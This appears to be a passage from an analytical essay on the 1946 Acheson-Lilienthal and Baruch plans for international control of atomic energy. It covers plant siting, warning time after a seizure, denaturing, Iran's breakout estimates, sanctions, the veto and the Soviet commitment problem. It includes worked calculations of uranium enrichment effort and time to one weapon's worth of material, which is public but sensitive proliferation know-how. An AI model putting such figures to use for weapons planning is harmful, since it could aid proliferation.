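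Alliances raise a different difficulty. If ten countries each have a tenth of the capacity, each seems weak alone, but four acting together have 40 percent. The index of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission has an entry on the supremacy of "one nation or group of nations", with references to both the 1947 and the 1948 reports, so the Commission's members had at least considered the problem. They could have seen an example in their own membership. The Commission had twelve members and decided by majority, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946). If the ADA had given each member an equal share of the plants, the Soviet Union and Poland together would have had a sixth. With a delay of 30 days, a seizure by those two would have given them a lead until about day 38. If the other ten had moved first as a bloc, the Soviet Union and Poland could never have caught up. An even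 spread over countries could therefore have seemed balanced to Washington but not to Moscow.

Weak hosts add to this danger because a stronger neighbour might invade one to get its plants. Germany's conquest of Norway in 1940 gave it the works at Vemork, Europe's only large source of heavy water, which some types of reactor use. The consultants wanted protection against seizure by "any one nation", but the case they described was a state seizing plants in its own territory. A siting plan that also allows for conquest must count the plants a great power's army could reach, which may be far more than the number inside its borders.

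Dividing the plants equally would not make countries equally safe, either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that atomic weapons worked best against highly developed countries with centralised industry, such as the United States, and that authoritarian states could more easily use them by surprise. If they were right, a democracy would probably have the longer delay and more to lose during it, so the American government might have needed more than an equal share to feel equally secure. Other governments would hardly have accepted that as balanced.

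Finally, a balance that was right at the start might shift over time. The charter could fix the number of production plants in each country, but not how well local industry could support them or how many trained people would live nearby. The distribution of licensed power stations would change with the economy, since the consultants proposed to let countries bid for them. If denaturing turned out to be easy to undo, the fuel in those stations would be a stock of bomb material, distributed according to which countries had needed electricity and could pay for it.

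Political change could upset the balance faster than industrial change. A siting plan drawn up in 1946 might have treated Czechoslovakia and China as hosts independent of Moscow, but Communists took power in Prague in February 1948 and in Beijing the following year. To restore the balance, the ADA would have had to build new plants in some countries or close them in others, and each change would have altered the security of every host. The consultants wanted the charter to fix the locations so that nobody could easily change them, but this would also have made an imbalance hard to correct.

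## How long a seized plant takes to yield weapons

Spreading the plants over many countries limits the lead that a seizing state can gain, but other states still need time to respond before it has bombs. *Warning time* is the time from a seizure until the seizing state has a usable weapon. Custody works as a check only if the warning time is longer than other governments need to notice the seizure, decide what to do and act. Suppose that noticing takes 2 days, deciding 30 and acting 60, for a total of 92 days. A warning time of a year would leave about nine months to spare, while one of 20 days would run out before the governments had decided what to do. The same condition applies to any facility under custody, including an AI data centre.

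*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state that seized a plant would take "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect a war. It concluded that other nations would therefore have "a substantial period of time" to take every possible measure of defence.

### Where the year came from

The consultants published no calculation behind this estimate, and the output of the American plants was secret. They made the estimate conditional on a balanced siting plan, plants designed to be as safe as possible, and small stocks of dangerous material.

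The wartime record makes the figure plausible. Hanford's first large reactor started up in September 1944, and Los Alamos tested a plutonium device ten months later. A host that seized a working reactor would not have to start up a new one, but it might lose the ADA's foreign staff, and it would need many more bombs than one test device to have an arsenal. The estimate was for enough bombs to affect a war, so the first bomb could come much earlier. If a few bombs could devastate a country, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed, the warning time that mattered was shorter than the consultants' year.

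The consultants thought a state that diverted fuel from a licensed power station might need two or three years to make weapons, and would get only a small number. It would have to shut the reactor down, remove radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the denaturant and set up plants to make weapons. Losing a production plant was more dangerous because it already contained the equipment that was hardest to build. The consultants expected a rival that knew all the American theory but had no plants to need a major programme "surely lasting many years". Knowing the theory might save it a year or so, or no time at all. Most of the delay therefore came from building the plants and learning to run them.

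### Measures to lengthen the warning

Small stocks, low concentrations, plant design and denaturing were all meant to leave a host with more work to do after a seizure. A host that seized a small stock would have to make new material, and one that seized material in low concentration would have to run a separation plant before it could use the material in a bomb. Plant design could slow conversion to military use, as with the fixed iron and lead parts of the licensed power stations. For research reactors the consultants relied on low power, and calculated that even a dozen or more in one country would not produce enough material for explosives.

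These measures mostly affect what a host finds on the day it seizes a plant, and do much less to limit what it can make afterwards. The ADA's reactors were to produce plutonium that was already denatured, but a host that controlled a reactor could take the uranium out early. The plutonium would then contain less of the heavier isotopes that serve as a denaturant. Denaturing therefore protected the stocks, and the fuel in national power stations, better than the production plants.

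### The dispute over denaturing

The consultants claimed that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured. Denatured material would work in reactors with no essential loss, but no known method could make effective explosives from it unless the denaturant was removed. Removing it would take complex installations, though smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford. The consultants doubted that anyone would find a way to make explosives from the material without removing the denaturant, and were certain that doing so would take a very large scientific effort. They also warned that developments that were possible in principle might change this assessment.

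Because the technical facts were secret, readers could not check the claim. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the report and wrote that the whole plan's effectiveness depended on it. This was an overstatement, since the plan also relied on international ownership, control of the ore and strategic balance.

After consulting the State Department, General Groves called together twelve scientists who had worked on the bomb. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, and two of the report's consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas. In their statement, which the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, the scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety and that the consultants had never claimed it could. They added that denatured material could in some cases still make a weapon,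 though a much less effective one, whereas the consultants had made denaturing sound like a firmer barrier.

The scientists also estimated that building separation plants and using them to purify enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, bomb production could become significant after "some months". The scientists therefore thought it unwise to count on denaturing to delay bomb production by as much as a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

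That condition fits badly with the siting plan, which called for separation plants in several countries. A host that seized such a plant, along with a stock of denatured material, would already have the equipment to purify it. The scientists estimated that denaturing would add some months to the warning time in those countries. It would have added more in countries that had only licensed reactors and had not secretly built a separation plant. The scientists still thought it most probable that denaturing would help.

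### Plutonium and uranium since 1946

For plutonium, the consultants' claim has not held up. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" can make a nuclear weapon, though not all are equally convenient or efficient. The department had also acknowledged that the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, with a yield below 20 kilotons, according to a technical account reprinted by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. The heavier isotopes make a weapon harder to build because they give off stray neutrons and heat, but a host does not have to remove them before it can make a bomb.

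The claim was much sounder for uranium. Mixing uranium-235 with enough uranium-238, the common isotope, makes it unusable in a practical bomb until someone enriches it again. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants, still classes uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 as "indirect use" material. Ordinary power-station fuel, at under 5 percent, is in effect denatured.

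Denaturing uranium in this way also undermines one of the consultants' reasons for calling their licensed reactors safe, which was that the reactors would contain no extra uranium from which to make new bomb material. The only plentiful denaturant for uranium-235 is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A reactor with denatured uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium as it runs, and a chemical plant can extract the plutonium without separating isotopes.

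### What the centrifuge changed

Denatured uranium protects against a seizure for as long as it takes to enrich it again. In 1946 that meant using a huge plant like the one at Oak Ridge, where uranium gas took weeks or months to reach full enrichment. The gas centrifuge spins the gas at high speed so that the heavier atoms move outward. Engineers connect many centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly enriched gas to the next. A cascade can deliver enriched uranium within hours or days of starting. Centrifuges made enrichment cheap enough for several states to share commercial plants, but they shortened the time between seizing a plant and having bomb material.

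Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The work depends on how much uranium enters and leaves the plant and on the share of uranium-235 in each stream:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P is the weight of the enriched product in kilograms, F the weight of uranium fed in, and T the weight of the waste, called tails. The letters p, f and t are the shares of uranium-235 in product, feed and tails, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since no uranium disappears, F = P(p − t) / (f − t) and T = F − P.

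A common measure for a plant's output is the IAEA's *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. At 90 percent enrichment, a typical level for weapons, this is about 27.8 kilograms of uranium.

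If a host starts from natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, it must feed in about 6,060 kilograms to get the 27.8 kilograms of product. The three terms of the formula are then about 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, which gives 5,360 units. A plant with a capacity of 120,000 units a year, roughly enough to fuel one large power reactor, does about 329 units a day and would need 16 days. The same plant would need far less time if the host started from reactor fuel at 4.5 percent.

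| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in tails | Uranium fed in | Separative work | Days at 120,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 16 |
| 4.5 percent fuel | 0.3 percent | 590 kg | 1,660 units | 5 |
| 4.5 percent fuel | 0.711 percent | 650 kg | 1,280 units | 4 |

By the time uranium reaches 4.5 percent, a plant has done nearly 70 percent of the work of bringing it to 90 percent. A host in a hurry would also waste some fuel, because leaving more uranium-235 in the tails saves work. The last row uses about 60 kilograms more fuel than the row above it and finishes a day sooner. The stock would have to be small to lengthen the warning much, because the plant makes 650 kilograms of 4.5 percent fuel in about 12 days, and two weeks of output would be enough for the four-day route.

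These are minimum times for making the material. The host would first have to get the plant running under its own staff and change how its cascades work, since they were set up to make fuel. Afterward, it would have to turn the uranium into a weapon. The significant quantity is also in dispute. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument its analysts made earlier for the Natural Resources Defense Council, that the IAEA should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If they are right, the times in the table for one bomb shrink by the same factor.

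The consultants' estimate of a year, however, was for an arsenal. The same plant would need about 11 months to make 20 significant quantities from natural uranium, which is close to their estimate. It would need about 11 weeks from fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, provided the host had 13 tonnes of it. A plant ten times as large, still smaller than the biggest commercial plants, would take about a month from natural uranium and eight days from the enriched fuel.

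### Estimates for Iran

Analysts have had the most practice estimating such times for Iran's nuclear programme. Iran already owns its plants, but the question is still how long its government would need to make a bomb with them if it decided to. Analysts call the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon the *breakout time*, which does not include the time needed to build the weapon.

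The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's enrichment capacity and uranium stock so that, for at least ten years, breakout would take at least a year. The stock could not exceed 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67 percent or its equivalent, which contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Jon Wolfsthal, an official on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", according to the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. The 2015 negotiators had to limit the plants to get the year that the 1946 consultants had expected the technology of their day to provide.

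The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. The research service's October edition collects official American estimates from the following years. The most recent ones come from anonymous sources who described intelligence assessments to Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. The September 2023 estimate comes from a private research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, as reported in The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023).

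| Time of estimate | Uranium for one weapon | Building or finishing a weapon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the agreement | at least 1 year | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| March and April 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2023 | no figure | "several months" | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2023 | 12 days | no figure | The Algemeiner |
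| Before the strikes of June 2025 | probably under 1 week | 3 to 6 months, uranium included | Congressional Research Service, The Straits Times |
| After the strikes, and in May 2026 | no figure | 9 months to 1 year | The Straits Times |

The headline about 12 days shows how easily people confuse the two times. The institute had estimated how soon Iran could have the uranium for a weapon, not how soon it could have the weapon itself.

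Breakout fell from a year to a week mainly because Iran had better centrifuges and had already done most of the enrichment. By June 2025 it held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The formula gives about 62 units of work to turn 60 percent uranium into one significant quantity if the tails contain 20 percent, which is little more than one percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Iran's experience running the better machines also mattered, and an agreement cannot remove that experience as it can centrifuges and uranium. American officials expected breakout to take less than a year even if Iran returned to the 2015 limits.

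Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working. American analysts nevertheless put the time to a finished weapon at no more than a year, an estimate that had not changed after two more months of war in 2026. Reuters' sources linked this partly to the later attacks' mostly conventional targets. Iran also still had its enriched uranium, as far as analysts knew, and the IAEA estimated that it would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. In August 2026 experts were still saying that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year, according to ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026). The Congressional Research Service called the current timeline unclear in October.

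The published estimates are an imperfect guide to warning time. The 2015 estimate of one year assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had judged that it was more likely to use secret ones. Neither that government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and has been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since. Other governments might therefore not know when the warning time had begun.

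### How much of the year was peculiar to 1946

The time needed to make bomb material was the part of the consultants' figure that depended most on the technology of the day. With slow, enormous separation plants, this could take most of a year, but with centrifuges and a stock of reactor fuel it can take days. Their advice to keep stocks small and weak has held up better, since the size and enrichment of Iran's stock explain much of the fall in its breakout time. Their claim about plutonium was wrong for a different reason. Bombs made from impure plutonium were always possible in principle, and later work showed that they were practical.

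The way a state enriches uranium affects the time needed to build a weapon much less than the time needed to make the material. American analysts put the building time at about a year for Iran in 2015, and some later estimates were shorter. But a state can do much of this work before it seizes anything. If making the material takes M months, building the weapon takes B months, and the state has secretly done H months of the building beforehand, the warning time is roughly the larger of M and B − H. Suppose that B is 12 and H is 10. If M is also 12, as it might have been in 1946, the warning time is still a year. If M is half a month, the head start cuts the warning time from a year to two months. The consultants' plan forbade such weapons research outside the ADA, but a laboratory is much easier to hide than enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge.

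To guarantee that a host would need at least a year to produce the material for one bomb, an authority would now have to limit the size of its plants. A plant starting from natural uranium, with no enriched stock, could have a capacity of at most about 5,360 separative work units a year, less than a twentieth of what it takes to fuel one large power reactor.

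## How other states were meant to respond to a seizure

Warning time helps only if other states use it. After a host seized a plant, the other states could take over the ADA's plants on their own soil and start making bomb material themselves. They could punish the host together, by cutting off its trade or going to war. Or they could attack the seized plant to stop it before it made enough material for a bomb.

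Another government could respond by taking over the ADA plant on its own territory. It would need nobody's agreement and little force, since the ADA would have only a token guard there. It could do this in a day, but would then need about as long as the first state to make bombs. The plant that the first state seized would keep running, and countries without a plant could not respond in this way.

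Joint punishment requires the most agreement. Governments have to establish that a host broke the treaty, choose a penalty and divide the cost, all within the warning time. An embargo or a modest army might be enough against a small country, but punishing a great power could mean another world war.

One country with a strong air force could attack the seized plant alone, within days if it had bombers in range. It would have to act before the host country moved the plant's plutonium, because a bomb needs only a few kilograms. Some proposals for AI data centres would use a remote off-switch instead of bombers.

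### What the consultants relied on

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the similar plants in other countries "the real protection" and proposed no punishment for a state that seized a plant. Wu attributes this omission partly to Conant, who had warned the report's consultants at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant later said it would have been presumptuous for a technical group to advise on such a political subject.

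In private, the consultants expected other states to respond to a seizure with war. Wu quotes an example that one of them gave during the drafting, in which the ruler of an imaginary country called Ruritania decides to remove the denaturants from the material in a plant and sends soldiers to push the ADA's staff aside. He still needs about a year to make a bomb. The other member countries get no satisfactory answer about what has happened to their inspectors, so they go to war, starting with an air attack on the plant. They use conventional weapons, because the consultants did not envisage an international stock of atomic bombs.

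The Ruritania example helps explain why the consultants wanted a danger signal that was "clear, simple, and vivid" to the public, whose support a war would need. But it assumes that the other members are strong enough to bomb the plant and win the war, which would be much less certain if the Soviet Union or the United States had seized it.

### The argument over sanctions in Washington

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already argued in a January 1946 memorandum that effective sanctions were as vital as inspection, because no inspection system could be completely reliable. They wanted all other states to treat a violation as an act of war, even one by a permanent member of the Security Council. They admitted that carrying out this threat would probably plunge the world into atomic war, but thought the threat would make a violation less likely. Because a permanent member could veto action by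 the Council, the other states would have to agree among themselves, and the United Nations would in effect have broken down.

The Chiefs' idea of making the United States trustee of all atomic weapons was also a way to enforce a treaty. If anyone then tried to make atomic weapons, American bombs and the forces of other UN members could destroy their plants. The Chiefs saw less use in a pool of bombs under the Security Council, because a great power could veto its use against itself. The consultants did not say what should happen to the existing American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest this omission was probably deliberate, since many Americans wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to have them for policing.

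The dispute over sanctions intensified after Truman appointed Baruch. According to Wu, Baruch's staff told the Acheson and Lilienthal groups that their plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal conceded this, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could achieve absolute security. Their groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions would not work in the political conditions of the time. Baruch considered penalties indispensable, even though the ultimate penalty might be war. He estimated that the plan would give only three months to a year of warning, and thought new technology might shorten this further. Wu could not establish where the estimate came from.

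Baruch asked senior officers for advice, and they disagreed. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air forces supported them. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wanted the UN to outlaw atomic bombs except in retaliation for their unlawful use, and then only if a majority of the Security Council approved. He wrote that punishment for breaking the treaty must be "automatic and certain", but his proposal made atomic retaliation depend on a vote. Such retaliation would also come too late to stop a seizure, since a host would have to use a bomb first.

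Wu found that the officers' views played no part in the discussions that settled the policy. Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them. On 20 June, when a reporter asked him about the veto, he said he endorsed Baruch's statement with "all the provisions which are in it", according to the transcript in the Truman Library (1946).

### What Baruch proposed

Baruch presented the plan to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. He kept the ADA, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the distribution of its plants throughout the world. But he told the delegates that punishment was at "the very heart" of the security system, and listed five violations that the treaty should penalise:

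- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the ADA's activities
- creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to one

Other governments could usually establish a seizure from the facts alone. Wilful interference would be harder to prove, because they would have to decide whether the host meant to obstruct the ADA or had handled a strike or safety dispute badly. The consultants had tried to avoid judgments of intent, but Baruch's list made them necessary by including wilful interference.

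Baruch wanted the penalties to be as serious as the nations wished, and as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at the Nuremberg trials of German leaders. But he did not name a specific penalty or say whose forces would carry it out. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as leaving open the possibility of an atomic attack on a violator.

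Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized a plant, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. Presumably, he added, nobody would start a war with only one bomb. If so, his figure for one bomb was no more alarming than the consultants' estimate for an arsenal. He nevertheless concluded that a violation would leave too little time for a long discussion of how to respond.

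### The veto

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic violations. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the Commission. Delay was a weak reason for this, because 12 months' warning would leave the Council weeks to talk. The stronger reason is that a veto can prevent a decision however much time there is. Wu suggests that Baruch insisted on the exception because of growing mistrust of the Soviet Union. Americans thought the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator, and Soviet diplomats had already used the veto often.

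The American government had supported the veto in the Charter negotiations. It was unwilling to let the UN order American troops into a war without American consent, and it doubted that Congress would accept this. Baruch's exception would have bound the United States too, so a majority of the Council could have voted to punish it for retaking Oak Ridge.

In a memorandum described by Wu, the American delegation presented the exception to the veto as modest. It argued that the Council would still decide how to respond, that states would give up the veto freely by signing the treaty, and that the change would apply only to atomic energy. The delegation also pointed to Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It suggested that the treaty could define an armed attack to include some of the preparations for an atomic attack.

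The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set the penalties for violations in its own laws, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. A government that broke the ban would have been responsible for punishing itself. There would have been no international plants for a host country to seize. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations, Gromyko also proposed a committee to devise sanctions and stressed unanimity, but did not explicitly address the veto. He did so in July, saying that it would be wrong, and perhaps fatal, to undermine the permanent members' unanimity on any question of peace and security.

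The two governments were partly arguing about different vetoes. One was the Security Council veto over punishment, and the other was a possible veto over the control agency's daily work, such as inspecting a plant. The UNAEC's first report, at the end of 1946, ruled out both. An extract in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand states that the unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work" of the agency. According to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the treaty would also bar any veto that protected a wilful violator, and a grave violation might justify self-defence.

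In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed an opportunity by not asking which cases the Soviet government meant. The concession would not have settled the question of punishment, but it might have let inspectors work without asking Moscow's permission each time.

### Could a veto stop a war?

Several delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would already have collapsed and the veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same point publicly in September, writing that if any country violated the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declare war.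 Zaidi and Dafoe agree with these critics and call the veto strategically irrelevant.

As the critics said, a veto cannot physically prevent an attack on a state that seizes a plant. But it could affect whether the attack was lawful, because the Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. A host that seized a plant in its own territory would not yet have attacked anyone, so other governments could not easily claim self-defence. That could matter to a small country deciding whether to let foreign bombers use its airfields. A wider definition of armed attack in the atomic treaty would have dealt with this problem without abolishing the veto, if the Soviet Union had accepted it.

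Acheson thought the debate about enforcement was misguided. In late June, Doyle (1946) had advised him in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* that the Commission should settle what an international authority would do before taking up enforcement. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson told an adviser to the American delegation at the UN on 2 November that the world had no marshal or sheriff who could enforce the law automatically. He said that the aggressor Americans had in mind was the Soviet Union, and that if it broke a treaty, the signatories would divide into two blocs and go to war. He thought the Charter's planned peacekeeping forces would be useless against a major power. He called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said that Baruch had got the government into an insoluble problem, although he accepted that there must be some enforcement system.

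Acheson's argument applies less to small states. The Council could punish a small host that no permanent member protected. If a permanent member did protect it, abolishing the veto would let the other members vote for action, but they would still have to decide whether to risk war with that member.

### Who would bear the cost of punishment

Even governments that agreed a seizure was dangerous might prefer others to deal with it. Suppose two states can each attack the seizing host or wait. If at least one attacks, the danger ends and both states gain 10. Each state that attacks loses 6. The table shows one state's net gain under these invented figures.

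| | The other state attacks | The other state waits |
|---|---|---|
| This state attacks | 4 | 4 |
| This state waits | 10 | 0 |

Each state does better by waiting if the other attacks, but better by attacking if the other waits. If they cannot coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each waits with a probability of 60 percent. Neither can then do better by changing its own odds, and the chance that nobody attacks is 36 percent. In general, for n states with benefit b and cost k, the chance that nobody attacks is

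(k / b)^(n / (n − 1))

With ten states it rises to about 57 percent, because each has more others to rely on.

A treaty that promises punishment solves this problem only if states also lose something by staying out of the punishment. In the example, a state would have to lose more than 6 by waiting before it preferred to attack whatever the other state did. Baruch listed penalties for violators but none for countries that failed to help punish them. Abolishing the veto would have let a majority order a punishment, but some of its members would still have had to fight. According to Ross, by November Baruch's staff were trying to interpret Article 51 as creating an obligation of self-defence as well as a right. This would have addressed the weakness, at least on paper, but Acheson did not think it very important.

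Punishment looks less likely in the game than it would be if one state had much more to lose than the others. If the United States gained 30 from stopping the host and no other state gained more than 5, the others could safely leave the attack to the United States. Punishment would then depend on one government's decision, with or without a treaty.

### When taking over one's own plants avoids the problem

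Taking over the plants at home is different because most of the protection goes to the state that does it. Suppose having its own source of bomb material is worth 8 to a state when the host is making bombs, and taking over the plants sets it back 3 in money, lost cooperation and damage to the ADA. The state then gains 5 by acting, whatever the others do. It does not need a vote or a promise from anyone, and it cannot get the same protection by waiting for others to act. This is the best argument for the consultants' decision to leave sanctions aside.

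A host that expects this response has less reason to seize a plant, because it will soon lose its lead. But the response does not force the host to return the plant, and it leaves several countries making bombs instead of one. It also does not protect a country without a plant, which the host might threaten with its first few weapons.

Allies may still rely on each other to respond. If an ally's bombs would provide 6 of the 8 units of protection, a state's own plants add only 2, less than the 3 it would lose by responding, so it waits. This does no harm if the ally acts, but if each of two allies counts on the other, neither acts. The response then involves a smaller share of the world's plants than the siting plan assumed, and the host keeps its lead for longer.

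### When it starts a race

Countries that take over their own plants also frighten each other. Suppose two rivals both have plants, and each loses 6 when the other takes over its own plants. The cost and protection are the same as before.

| | The rival takes over its plants | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| This state takes over its plants | −1 | 5 |
| This state waits | −6 | 0 |

Each state does better by acting, whatever its rival does, so both act and end up at −1, which is worse than if both had waited. If each state lost only 2 from its rival's takeover, both would end up at 3 and the response would be worthwhile. The losses add up with more rivals, so spreading the plants among many independent hosts can make the race that follows more damaging, even though it shortens a seizing state's lead.

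The race could also start by mistake. A government that suspects another of seizing a plant can take over its own. Doing so gains it 8 if the suspicion is right and loses it 3 either way. Ignoring how its rivals would react, it should act once it thinks the probability of a seizure is above 3/8, or 37.5 percent. In the earlier example of a control treaty, an anomaly in a plant's accounts raised the probability of cheating to 17 percent, while a takeover by force raised it to 95 percent. The government would therefore wait after the anomaly and act after the takeover.

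If honest hosts sometimes sent troops into a plant during a riot, the probability after a takeover would fall to 67 percent. That is still above the threshold, so the government would act and be wrong about one time in three. If taking over its own plants cost 6 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 75 percent and it would wait for better evidence. The ADA could raise the cost by relying on foreign specialists who would leave after a takeover, but this would also slow the response to a real seizure.

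## The move from American monopoly to balance, and why the plan failed

The strategic balance assumed that the ADA already had plants in many countries. To get there from the monopoly of 1946, the American government would have to give up its lead, and other governments would have to trust it to do so. Section IV of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* discusses this transition but leaves most of the timetable to negotiators.

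### Ore first, bombs last

The transition had two periods. In the first, before the ADA existed, governments would negotiate and ratify a charter. In the second, the ADA would take on its duties one after another. The consultants thought the plan would work only if a few steps came in a fixed order. They thought the rest could follow many different schedules, and that the choice among them would affect only whether governments accepted the plan. They treated that choice as a separate question for diplomats, but the Soviet Union later made the schedule one of its main reasons for refusing.

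The ADA first had to gain control of raw materials, which required access to every country. Its charter might require it to certify that it controlled the ore before taking certain other steps. Meanwhile, it could set up laboratories, let researchers use radioactive tracers and small reactors, and perhaps keep accounts of what the American plants produced. Negotiators would have to set dates for changes to the main American assets: the uranium supplies, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bombs, the stock of undenatured material, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants wrote that some would have to close, others would pass to the ADA, and others would get counterparts abroad.

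The United States would also release its knowledge in steps. Delegates to the UNAEC needed enough theory to understand the proposals and to see that the Americans were not hiding anything important. When the ADA began work in a field, it would need everything known about that field, including practical methods. It would therefore get mining information early, and weapons information only when it began weapons research.

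To judge how much the first step would reveal, the consultants used a December 1945 report in which seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the project's secrets into items to release at once, items to release eventually, and items to keep secret unless there was international control. Everything the UNAEC needed was already public, in the group for immediate release, or among about a third of the items for eventual release.

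### A reassurance to Americans

To reassure American readers, the consultants pointed out that some of the ADA's plants would be in the United States throughout the transition. If the plan broke down at any time, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They added that this advantage would depend on "material things" and less and less on other countries' ignorance.

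This was a good argument to put to an American senator, but Soviet officials could also read in the published report that a breakdown at any point would leave their country behind, and that the United States would lose little by causing one. The table shows what each government would have done at each step, with the bombs last, as in Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the plan.

| Step | Soviet Union | United States | American position after a breakdown |
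|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on the charter | Takes part | Releases some theory | Bombs and plants unchanged |
| Raw materials | Opens its territory and gives up control of its ore | Does the same, but keeps its bombs | Bombs and plants unchanged, with knowledge of Soviet ore |
| Plants and stocks | Gets ADA plants, but may have none of its own | Transfers Oak Ridge and Hanford to the ADA | Bombs, and plants it can seize |
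| Bombs | Has none to give up | Gives up its bombs | Plants it can seize, as in other host countries |

The consultants did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. According to estimates that Zaidi and Dafoe collected, the country had about 7 at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. If the transition had begun in early 1947 and American production had continued at the same rate, the American lead in bombs would have grown while Soviet territory was being surveyed. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the transition.

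### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from a bargain, but one must act first and cannot rely on the other to act later. Under the 1946 plan, the Soviet government would have had to open its territory before the Americans gave up their bombs. By the time their turn came, the Americans might have had more reason to keep the bombs than at the start.

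In the late 1940s American planners had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about where anything was. A survey of Soviet uranium, with inspectors entitled to travel, would have given them some of this information, so the Soviet Union had reason to be wary of it. In July 1946 Henry Wallace raised with Truman the Soviet concern that inspections could prepare the way for an attack. Some Americans did want such an attack. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

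The American concessions were also easier to reverse than the Soviet ones. If the talks failed after the Americans had scrapped their bombs, they could take over Hanford and make more. Once the Soviet government had revealed where its mines were, it could not make that information secret again.

The Baruch Plan made this worse. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the United States gave up little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could take the information and then leave. Under Baruch's terms, bomb production would end only when an adequate control system was working, and the American government would form its own view of whether that condition had been met. Wu writes that Baruch had also assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement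 without the consent of Congress. Even a president who intended to complete the transition could therefore not have promised that Congress would allow it.

Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game".

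A simple calculation shows what the Soviet government had to weigh. Let G be its gain if the plan was completed, L its loss if it opened its territory and the Americans then kept their bombs, and A the value of refusing and building its own bomb. If q is the probability that the Americans would finish, joining was better than refusing only if

qG − (1 − q)L > A

which is the same as

q > (A + L) / (G + L)

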